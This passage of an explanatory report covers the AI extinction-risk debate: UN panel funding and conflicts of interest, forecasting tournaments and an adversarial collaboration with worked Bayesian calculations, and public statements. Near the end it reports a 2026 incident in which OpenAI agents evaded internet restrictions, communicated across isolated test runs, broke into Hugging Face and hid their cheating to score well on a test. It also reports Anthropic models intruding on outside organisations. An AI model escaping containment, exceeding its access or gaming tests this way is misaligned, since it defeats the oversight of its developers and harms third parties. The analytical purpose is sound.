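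Other documents support part of the allegation. The Guardian, which has also received Omidyar money, added a note to one of its series saying that the Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought Anthropic shares. BizPac Review's *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026) quotes the note and complains that it omits the size of the stake. The Daily Caller News Foundation, also a conservative outlet, made the same complaint. Both outlets were criticizing the newspaper, but the disclosure is equally relevant to the panel.

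| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| An Omidyar fund supported the panel | Shown, in the panel's own report |
| The Omidyar Network bought Anthropic shares | Shown, by a disclosure in the Guardian |
| The panel has close ties to people who financed OpenAI | Alleged by Ahmed; the Omidyar disclosure concerns only Anthropic |
| The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest | Reported by Ahmed |
| A donor influenced what the panel wrote | Not shown |

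The panel has not published enough to show whether it received a small grant from a fund with a trivial holding, which would be an embarrassment, or half its budget from a large shareholder, which would be a serious problem.

Four days before Ahmed's article, the panel published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings: the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, and the graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The brief is good evidence that the panel is not protecting AI companies, since a panel that wanted to would not have written this about one of the largest. But it is almost no evidence against Sacks's suspicion, because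 in his account the large companies want frightening findings.

On the day the brief came out, some of the panel's members warned reporters against apocalyptic language. Asked about public warnings such as Jacob Coxon's, Barral said, "Investing in fear is not that helpful," according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Because Barral works for Google DeepMind, a suspicious reader could take this as the company's view. Yet Maria Ressa, a journalist who has spent years criticising technology companies, said at the same event that the truth was "far more nuanced" than extinction or nothing, and Bengio called for rational discussion rather than shouting. Barral's employer can't explain an opinion shared by people who don't work for such a company, but it does explain why fewer people are reassured when she expresses it.

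### A separate commission with executives on it

Also in the summer of 2026, the UN and its telecommunications agency, the ITU, convened the AI for Good Global Commission. Axios revealed it on 1 July, the day the scientific panel published its report, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, listed the members. The co-chairs are Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda. The first members included Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Aidan Gomez of Cohere, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, along with the president of Estonia and officials from five other countries.

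Benioff said the commission would work on AI infrastructure, on uses in health, education, food and disaster response, and on trust and safety. It doesn't assess science. A reasonable argument for including the executives is that a body that wants data centres and working products needs people who can supply them. The commission planned to meet in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the governments' dialogue closed there.

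The two bodies are easy to confuse, and two companies have people on both. Savarese and Tadesse sit on the scientific panel. Savarese works for the company Benioff runs, and Tadesse works for the company of which Smith is president. There is no evidence that Benioff or Smith has tried to influence the panel. But the UN had promised governments a panel free of undue influence from technology companies, and it then gave seats on the other body to the leaders of two panel members' employers.

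*UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that the panel depends on AI companies through more than its membership. The UN wants AI to spread quickly to poorer countries, but a country that builds its own data centres can still rely on Nvidia's chips, cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon, and OpenAI's models. A proposed Global Fund on AI, which the panel thinks may help, could rely on the same firms for computing power and expertise. McNeil also doubts that a panel can be purely scientific when it advises on how countries should attract private investment. If he is right, a panel with no company employees would still be part of an institution that needs the companies' cooperation.

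### What can disclosure, recusal and pooled funding fix?

Tucker and colleagues compare what three older bodies do with declarations of interest, which the United Nations also requires of its panel members.

| Body | Who sees an expert's declaration |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, through a searchable database of individual forms |
| World Health Organization | Disclosed before meetings and reports |
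| IPCC | A standing committee, in confidence |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Members must disclose, but the first report contains no declarations |

The medicines agency's system lets anyone check a particular expert without permission. The WHO's system lets people object before the advice is final. The IPCC's confidentiality may encourage frank answers, but outsiders have to trust the committee. Tucker and colleagues recommend the medicines agency's approach for the AI panel because the panel itself warns about concentrated power. That seems right, since suspicion is the main problem and a confidential review can do little to reduce it.

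Under the IPCC's policy, an expert who holds a strong opinion but gains nothing from it doesn't have a conflict of interest, and an AI panel would need to make the same distinction. Much of the dispute over effective altruism is about beliefs and friendships, which a form about shareholdings wouldn't reveal. Asking about past public positions, as the US National Academies do, would reveal more of them.

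Disclosure only tells readers about a tie, whereas recusal removes the member from decisions on a particular topic. Three of the panel's members would have to step aside from the brief on OpenAI, for example, because their employers had something to gain or lose from the findings. Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI, and Microsoft is one of its largest investors. The panel would lose little by leaving these members out of one brief. But so much of the annual report concerns models from the same few companies that strict recusal would leave them with almost nothing to do.

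Tucker and colleagues want the panel's donors to pay into a common pot, so that no donor's money funds a particular piece of work. They also want a firewall between the scientists and the UN office that coordinates their secretariat. A partial firewall already exists, because the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content and to the UN's university on administration. But staff from the coordinating office also handle the fundraising. Pooling would make it harder for Germany or Omidyar to favour one topic. It would not correct a bias that all the donors shared, and the panel would still have to keep its donors willing to give, because it depends on voluntary gifts.

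A simpler policy would exclude everyone with ties to industry. On the UN panel, that would remove the four employees of American firms and probably the five or more members who have their own businesses. The panel would lose some of the few people who know firsthand how companies train and test large models, even though companies make nine in ten notable models. Extending the rule to industry grants would exclude many university researchers as well. Some of the members lost would be African, since Tadesse works for Microsoft and Marivate co-founded a company. The panel might gain credibility with critics of the industry but lose legitimacy with the developing countries that wanted a voice in it. Keeping people with industry ties as witnesses, who answer questions but don't vote on the text, would preserve most of their knowledge with fewer drawbacks.

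None of these measures deals with evidence that only developers can produce. Even a panel with no conflicts of interest would have to rely on the tests that companies chose to release. The direct remedy is to give outsiders a legal right to test models and publish the results. This is close to the audits and embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, which Sacks calls regulatory capture. Without such a law, a panel could ask companies to commit, before anyone runs a test, to publishing its results, and could name the companies that refuse.

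## Do the two sides converge when they reason together under agreed rules?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the standing panel of AI experts, has tested twice whether opponents agree more after working through the evidence together. In 2022 and 2023 it recruited people who disagreed about catastrophic risk, paid them to exchange arguments, and compared their estimates before and after. The two sides ended almost as far apart as they began. In the second experiment, the institute also looked for the reasons and found little support for some common explanations.

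### The 2022 persuasion tournament

Forecasting tournaments usually reward people for being right, but nobody can wait until 2100 to be rewarded for a forecast about that year. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, which has "slow accuracy feedback". Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters, then helped to run one with different rewards. Participants could earn bonuses for writing explanations that persuaded others and accurately predicting the other participants' forecasts.

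According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in the tournament, about half of them superforecasters and half experts. It ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated the questions again before submitting new individual forecasts.

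The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups were further apart on AI than on any other threat, and closest on nuclear war.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite financial incentives. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), likewise finds that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

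People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile the world is, which evidence about AI would not settle.

Critics had simpler explanations. Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, noted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the organisers had hoped to reach a consensus by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. He suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime, and another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. About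 half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The institute designed its second experiment partly to answer these complaints. In April and May 2023, it ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together under rules they accept in advance. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the result.

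The study had 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who, in the tournament, had all put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1%. The organisers chose sceptics who had explained their forecasts well. For the concerned group, they wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, suggested the first names, and the organisers then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject.

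Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year. A disaster that killed billions but allowed a recovery would not count.

The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky that makes the case for worrying about AI. Participants then argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

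The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but little of that fall came from the sceptics persuading them. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said that governments and the public had reacted to the newly released GPT-4 more seriously than they had expected. Another went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI still takes over but doesn't kill everybody. Only one pointed to better evidence on a relevant precedent, the fate of other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared.

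### Ignorance was not the problem

Many people with the catastrophic view believe that sceptics don't know the arguments. Field's survey offers some support for this, since the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried. But the survey can't show whether studying the subject makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to study it.

The collaboration is better evidence, because the sceptics studied the subject and remained sceptical. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave much the same lists. Both knew the sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. They also knew the concerned group pointed to fast progress, the unsolved problem of giving AI the right goals, and companies' incentives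 to be careless. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper understanding might take longer.

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that critics can always demand more engagement, and that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not. His point is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by trying 1,000 hours.

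### How to score a crux

The participants' main task was to find events, mostly before 2030, that would change their minds about the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into forecasting questions, 33 to be answered in about ten minutes each and four in about an hour each. Participants estimated the probability of each event, and the probability they would give to existential catastrophe if that event happened.

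A shocking event that almost certainly won't happen is a poor crux by this method, because few people will ever learn anything from it. The organisers therefore scored the change that a person should expect on average. Let *u* be someone's present estimate of existential catastrophe and *c* the chance they give to the event. Let *u₁* be their estimate if the event happens and *u₀* their estimate if it doesn't. The value of information is then:

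VOI = c × D(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × D(u₀, u)

D is the distance between two probabilities on a logarithmic scale, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms give changes in small probabilities more weight than subtraction would. In percentage points, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is a thirtieth as large as a rise from 15% to 18%, but its score is about a ninth as large.

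Suppose someone puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 20% and the chance of a particular event at 35%. They would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 28% if the event happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. With base-10 logarithms, the event scores 0.0045, about 2% of the 0.217 for learning with certainty whether AI will cause the catastrophe. This was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

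A second measure, the value of discrimination, shows whether an event would bring two people closer. If *a* and *b* are their estimates, it is the disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect afterwards:

VOD = J(a, b) − [m × J(a₁, b₁) + (1 − m) × J(a₀, b₀)]

Here J(a, b) is D(a, b) + D(b, a), which counts the distance in both directions, and *m* is a compromise between the probabilities the two people assign to the event. A positive score means they should expect to converge, and a negative score means they should expect to move further apart.

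### The best crux, worked through

The best crux concerned METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could do three things: plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting. The organisers compared all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In 49 of them, one of the question's two versions narrowed the disagreement more than any other question did.

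Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, to whom they gave the names Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

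The compromise chance comes from their odds. Blake's 15% is odds of 0.176 and Yael's 31.5% is odds of 0.460. The geometric mean of the two is 0.285, which converts back to a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7

So the best crux closes about one point of a gap of nearly 23. On the logarithmic scale, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%. (Rosenberg and colleagues give the reduction as 1.2 points, because they apply the logarithmic percentage to the ordinary gap.)

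The table also shows that this pair would move further apart if evaluators found the abilities, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would get closer only if the years passed and nothing happened, because Yael would then worry a little less. Even this small convergence depends on the compromise. At Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, since she can't consistently expect new evidence to lower her estimate. At Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. So the experiment predicts convergence only to the extent that Blake is right about what evaluators will find.

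Blake is more stubborn than most sceptics on this question. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if evaluators found the abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. Both groups would therefore treat the same finding as a serious warning. This shared response may be more useful to a neutral forum than the 5%, because a panel could agree on the test in advance, much as the National Academies did with their if-then strategy for biology.

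### Whose change of mind would count?

The other cruxes had less in common. The table gives each group's median answers for six events that could happen by 2030. The "if yes" and "if no" columns show the chance of existential catastrophe the group would give if the event did or did not happen.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | If yes | If no | Sceptics: chance | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
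| Evaluators find the three abilities | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Two great powers declare war and fight for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
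| The US requires tests before AI is deployed | 80% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. The concerned group would worry much less if alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, became less worried, but the median sceptic would ignore the change. One sceptic said these researchers hadn't convinced him so far, so he saw no reason to follow them if they changed their views. Of all the questions, this was the worst for bringing the sides together, and it would probably widen the gap.

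This makes it harder for any panel to settle the dispute by authority. A statement from respected safety researchers would persuade people who already trust them, while a reassuring survey of superforecasters would persuade sceptics. The organisers think participants treated their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence rather than deferring to them, but each group still doubted the quality of evidence that would convince the other.

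Several popular topics of public argument were nearly useless as cruxes. Compulsory testing and faster American economic growth in this decade would change neither group's median estimate. World output growing more than 15% in a single year before 2070 mattered a lot to the concerned group, who gave it a 43% chance, while the sceptics gave it 2%. Ten of the 22 said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought it would show that humans had such AI under control.

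### More agreement about the next thousand years

The groups agreed much more about how capable AI will become than about how soon. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a collapse in human well-being.

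| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Participants were asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks to keep needing people, robotics to progress slowly, and the world to adopt new technology gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument.

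Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that both groups are worried about AI but disagree strongly about timing. This is slightly oversimplified, because the wider set of outcomes includes some far milder than extinction, and the groups remained far apart on whether AI would develop goals that required killing people. But some sceptics called their own estimates alarmingly high. One said that a 1% risk was high. Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that AI kills 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

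These sceptics think a small chance of disaster should guide policy, so they don't hold the dismissive view. The experiment therefore brought together people who disagreed about how likely disaster is. It had little to offer Emily Bender or Heidy Khlaaf, who object to asking for such an estimate, or Marc Andreessen, who fears regulation more than AI. A forum that used the same method would leave out much of the dismissive side.

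The two groups' forecasts reflected different habits of reasoning. Sceptics thought extinction would require every event in a long series to happen, so they multiplied the probabilities and got a small number. Concerned participants thought the same way about survival. One of them said that sceptics assume success by default, while the concerned group assumes failure. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, or that humans will live on safely alongside something smarter than they are.

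### How the forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that now have answers. Nearly everyone had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. For that result and the results of three language and mathematics tests, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%.

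This supports the catastrophic side less than it seems to. All four results reflect the same surge in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than four. The experts had also expected more progress than superforecasters did in green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, but were less accurate there. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. Most importantly, accuracy on the short-term questions barely correlated with people's estimates of extinction risk, so a good record so far doesn't show whose view of 2100 to trust.

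One of the collaboration's questions also seems to have been answered, four years early. Its list of famous problems included the Riemann hypothesis, unproven since 1859, which AI helped to prove in November 2026. The sceptics had given such an event a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. By both groups' own account, it should change their views very little. The median sceptic's estimate of extinction risk would go to 0.12%, and the concerned group's median would end up slightly lower than if the problems had stayed unsolved. Even spectacular results like this may not settle the argument over extinction.

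The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents is closer to what both groups said would matter. It doesn't answer the METR question, which depends on an evaluator finding that models can copy themselves, gain resources and resist shutdown. It does fit another crux, about whether a developer would try to disable its own system because of power-seeking such as autonomous hacking. The answer to that one would depend on whether OpenAI tried to disable the model because of the hacking.

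The institute has since moved from small experiments to its standing panel. In the first results, published in November 2025, it reported few differences between superforecasters and experts in their forecasts of AI's progress and effects. Where they did differ, experts usually expected faster change. In 2026, the panel estimated the chance of catastrophe at 2% or 10%, depending on the speed of progress. Both estimates were below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without any condition. Different people answered, so the lower estimates don't show that experts have become less worried. The 2022 tournament may have attracted unusually worried experts.

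### Small samples, odd samples and distant dates

That possibility is one of the main objections to both experiments. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement argued that experts who agree to spend months debating the end of the world are probably more open to strange ideas than those who decline. The collaboration's funder, which also donates to work on AI risk, helped choose the participants on one side.

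The organisers never claimed that either sample represented its field. For the collaboration, they wanted people who could make the best case for worry, partly because critics of the tournament had complained that its experts couldn't. That makes sense for a study of why people disagree, but it means the 20% and 0.12% figures don't show what experts and forecasters in general believe.

With only 11 people in each group, chance could also affect the rankings. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing groups of 11 from their participants, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and ranking the cruxes again each time. The concerned group's top few cruxes stayed the same. Much of the sceptics' ranking was noise, though the question about superforecasters' opinions ranked fairly consistently. Answers could also change with the time spent on a question. When asked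 quickly for a forecast that assumed two successive AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first, the concerned group's median rose to 37%. When people spent an hour on the question, the median was 17%, below where they had started.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of extinction. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years. Wording can also greatly affect estimates. In a survey linked to the tournament, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in...") instead of percentages. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom had already thought about the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities.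 That is plausible, but the tournament didn't test it.

Karger concedes that researchers don't know how to elicit such small probabilities well, and that both groups may be wrong. He argues that politicians who debate AI already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them, and that writing down numbers at least lets people say where they differ. He compares the numbers with the surveys of expected inflation that central banks have followed for decades. The comparison is too generous, because economists find out every year how wrong they were about inflation, and his forecasts can't be checked that way. But his argument is a reasonable case for using the numbers to record the disagreement, a more modest aim than measuring the risk.

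The finding that the two sides failed to converge is also more reliable than the estimates themselves. Even if 0.12% is the wrong number, 80 hours of argument barely changed it. The experiments can't show whether AI is unusual, because Rosenberg and colleagues ran no similar project on another subject. They ask whether people so far apart on another topic would have moved more.

A forum that borrowed their method would need to choose referees both sides accept, because a crux can settle a disagreement only if both sides trust whoever judges it. In their version, researchers at Open Philanthropy were to decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe and which evaluators counted as similar to METR, and a panel chosen by the concerned group would rule on whether anyone had solved alignment.

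### Debates, joint statements and signatures

Public debates use different rules and reward different behaviour. In June 2023, weeks after the collaboration ended, the Munk Debates in Toronto considered the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, while Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The audience voted before and after, and the side that gained votes won. Support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

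The vote measured whether the debate persuaded the audience, not the speakers, who had every reason to defend their positions rather than admit doubt. The motion was also so vague that people who disagreed widely about the risk could have voted for it, including someone who put extinction at 1% and thought that too great a risk and someone who put it at 50%. The collaboration's participants had to give a number and say what would change it, so an outsider can learn more from the collaboration than from the debate.

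When opponents write together, they can choose which points to agree on. In 2025 several of the people behind *AI 2027*, in which AI automates its own development and escapes human control within a few years, wrote a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, published in the magazine Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it becomes far more general, but that if companies soon built and deployed a system able to do almost everything people can, it would not be normal. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should be more open with governments and the public.

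They still disagreed about how soon such a system might arrive and how fast the world could adopt it. The institute's experiments are consistent with this. Sceptics expected powerful AI but a slow takeover, and the 2026 panel's estimates rose with the speed of progress. The joint statement shifted the argument from whether AI is dangerous to what kind of AI would be dangerous, and when. It is probably the best example so far of opponents setting out their disagreement themselves. But it was written by a few people who were willing to take part and spoke only for themselves, and nobody measured whether writing it changed their estimates.

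A signed statement can bring together many more people if its claim is narrow enough. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Tegmark signed, and so did the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has argued for years that fears of an AI apocalypse are overblown. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

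Someone who expects AI to cause extinction and an accelerationist can both sign the statement, because it is about a contradiction between a company's words and its conduct, which they can see without estimating the risk. The first can object that Anthropic is building the technology that will cause extinction. The accelerationist can object that the company frightens the public and invites regulation while profiting from the same technology. They would want opposite remedies, since the first might ask Anthropic to stop building AI and the accelerationist might ask it to stop warning people about AI.

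## Why does new evidence not settle the dispute?

The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration ended with median risk estimates of 20% and 0.12%. Such a wide gap can easily make each side suspect the other of ignoring the evidence, even though two people can accept the same evidence, reason correctly and still end up further apart than they began.

### How shared evidence can widen a gap

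Bayes' rule says how far a new piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in odds, which divide the chance that a claim is true by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule is then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, another thinks there is a 0.12% chance, and both accept that some event is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. That factor of ten is the likelihood ratio, and each person multiplies their odds by it after seeing the event. The first person's odds rise from 0.25 to 2.5, a probability of 71%. The second person's odds rise from 0.0012 to 0.012, a probability of 1.2%. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 70, even though both have reasoned correctly.

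In odds, their disagreement hasn't changed at all. The first person's odds were about 208 times the second's before the event, and they still are. More evidence of the same strength would eventually bring the percentages together, but the gap would grow further first:

| Pieces of evidence | Concerned person | Sceptic | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| One | 71.4% | 1.2% | 70.2 |
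| Two | 96.2% | 10.7% | 85.4 |
| Three | 99.6% | 54.6% | 45.0 |
| Four | 99.96% | 92.3% | 7.6 |

The four pieces would have to be independent. Four reports about one incident count as little more than one.

Reassuring evidence narrows the gap faster. If both people saw evidence that was ten times more likely in a world without the danger, their estimates would fall to 2.4% and 0.012%, less than three percentage points apart. The collaboration's best crux followed the same pattern, since its typical pair would move closer together only if evaluators found nothing alarming.

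Evidence can also bring people together when it undermines the sceptic's particular reason for doubt, because it then means more to the sceptic than to the concerned person. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the economics writer Noah Smith recalls arguing in 2023 that language models did not threaten humanity's survival because they could only talk to people. That argument fails once AI can act for itself, and by February 2026 Smith was much more worried about AI killing people. Someone who had never relied on that argument would have learned less from its failure.

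A sceptic who keeps getting more worried may still be reasoning well. People who expect good news should usually get it, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out an exception. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance of superintelligence and a 2% chance of disaster if it arrives, which makes their current estimate of disaster 1.8%. Most likely superintelligence will arrive and the estimate will rise to 2%, though there is a 10% chance that it won't arrive and the estimate will drop to zero. They can therefore expect to become slightly more worried.

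In all these examples, people agree on how strong the evidence is. A real event in the summer of 2026 showed how much they can disagree about that too.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards for the purpose. Between May and July, AI agents got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet, communicated across test runs that should have stayed separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face's. They did this to do well on the test, and no human directed the individual steps. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a powerful model built only for internal research was mainly responsible.

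Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible. Early accounts suggested that one or two agents had carried it out. In August, the evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Anthropic searched its records and admitted that its models had broken into three outside organisations. None of these incidents seems to have caused serious damage.

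### Two explanations in the UN panel's brief

On 21 September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, which was about the incident. The brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, draws on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research.

The panel's default explanation is that security is poor and safeguards are not improving as fast as AI's capabilities. The more serious explanation is that current training methods can produce agents that pursue unintended goals and hide that they are doing so.

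These explanations suggest different remedies. Greater competence makes ordinary mistakes rarer, but it makes a system with the wrong goal more dangerous, because the system pursues that goal more skilfully. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel calling the break-in "a documented example of this second pattern", since the agents pursued a goal "that developers had not assigned", which was to cheat on the test.

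Both explanations can be true. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Yoshua Bengio says loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Poor security explains the environment, and training may explain the goal.

The panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats its uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. It reviews safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity without recommending any. This is more even-handed than its July report, which gave little space to disagreement about loss of control. But according to the press release, "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and a sceptic could fairly reply that OpenAI hadn't used that model properly.

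The claim about unassigned goals is also open to dispute. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argued soon after the disclosure that the system followed its instructions and formed no goal of its own. It was "just trying to cheat on a test", he wrote in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, though he still considered the incident a wake-up call. His disagreement with the panel is partly about words, since cheating could be described as a new goal or as a bad way of pursuing the old one. The agents' attempts to hide their cheating fit the panel's description better, but Marcus wrote before METR had reported.

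The likelihood ratio also depends on how a person explains the break-in. Someone who blames careless security would expect break-ins like this even if AI never threatens humanity, so their ratio is close to one and their estimate should hardly change. Someone who thinks training routinely produces unwanted goals would use a much higher ratio.

### Who changed their mind?

A single event can also provide evidence in both directions. *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, lists three lessons someone could draw from the break-in. It happened sooner and more dramatically than expected, which is a reason to worry more. The other two lessons are reasons to worry less. Hugging Face defended itself successfully with the help of supposedly inferior Chinese models, and as far as anyone could tell in July, nobody was harmed.

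Suppose two people know the same facts, both start at 20%, and both multiply their odds by three for the first lesson. One then halves the odds for each of the other two lessons and ends at 16%. The other ignores those two lessons, thinking that an early failure would probably have been harmless in any case, and ends at 43%.

Most people who wrote about the break-in kept their earlier view. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) still feared what people would do to one another with AI more than AI itself. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026), a columnist and former software developer was disturbed that AI had broken out of a test environment, but was still not persuaded by "many of the doom scenarios" and wanted governments to pay more attention to jobs.

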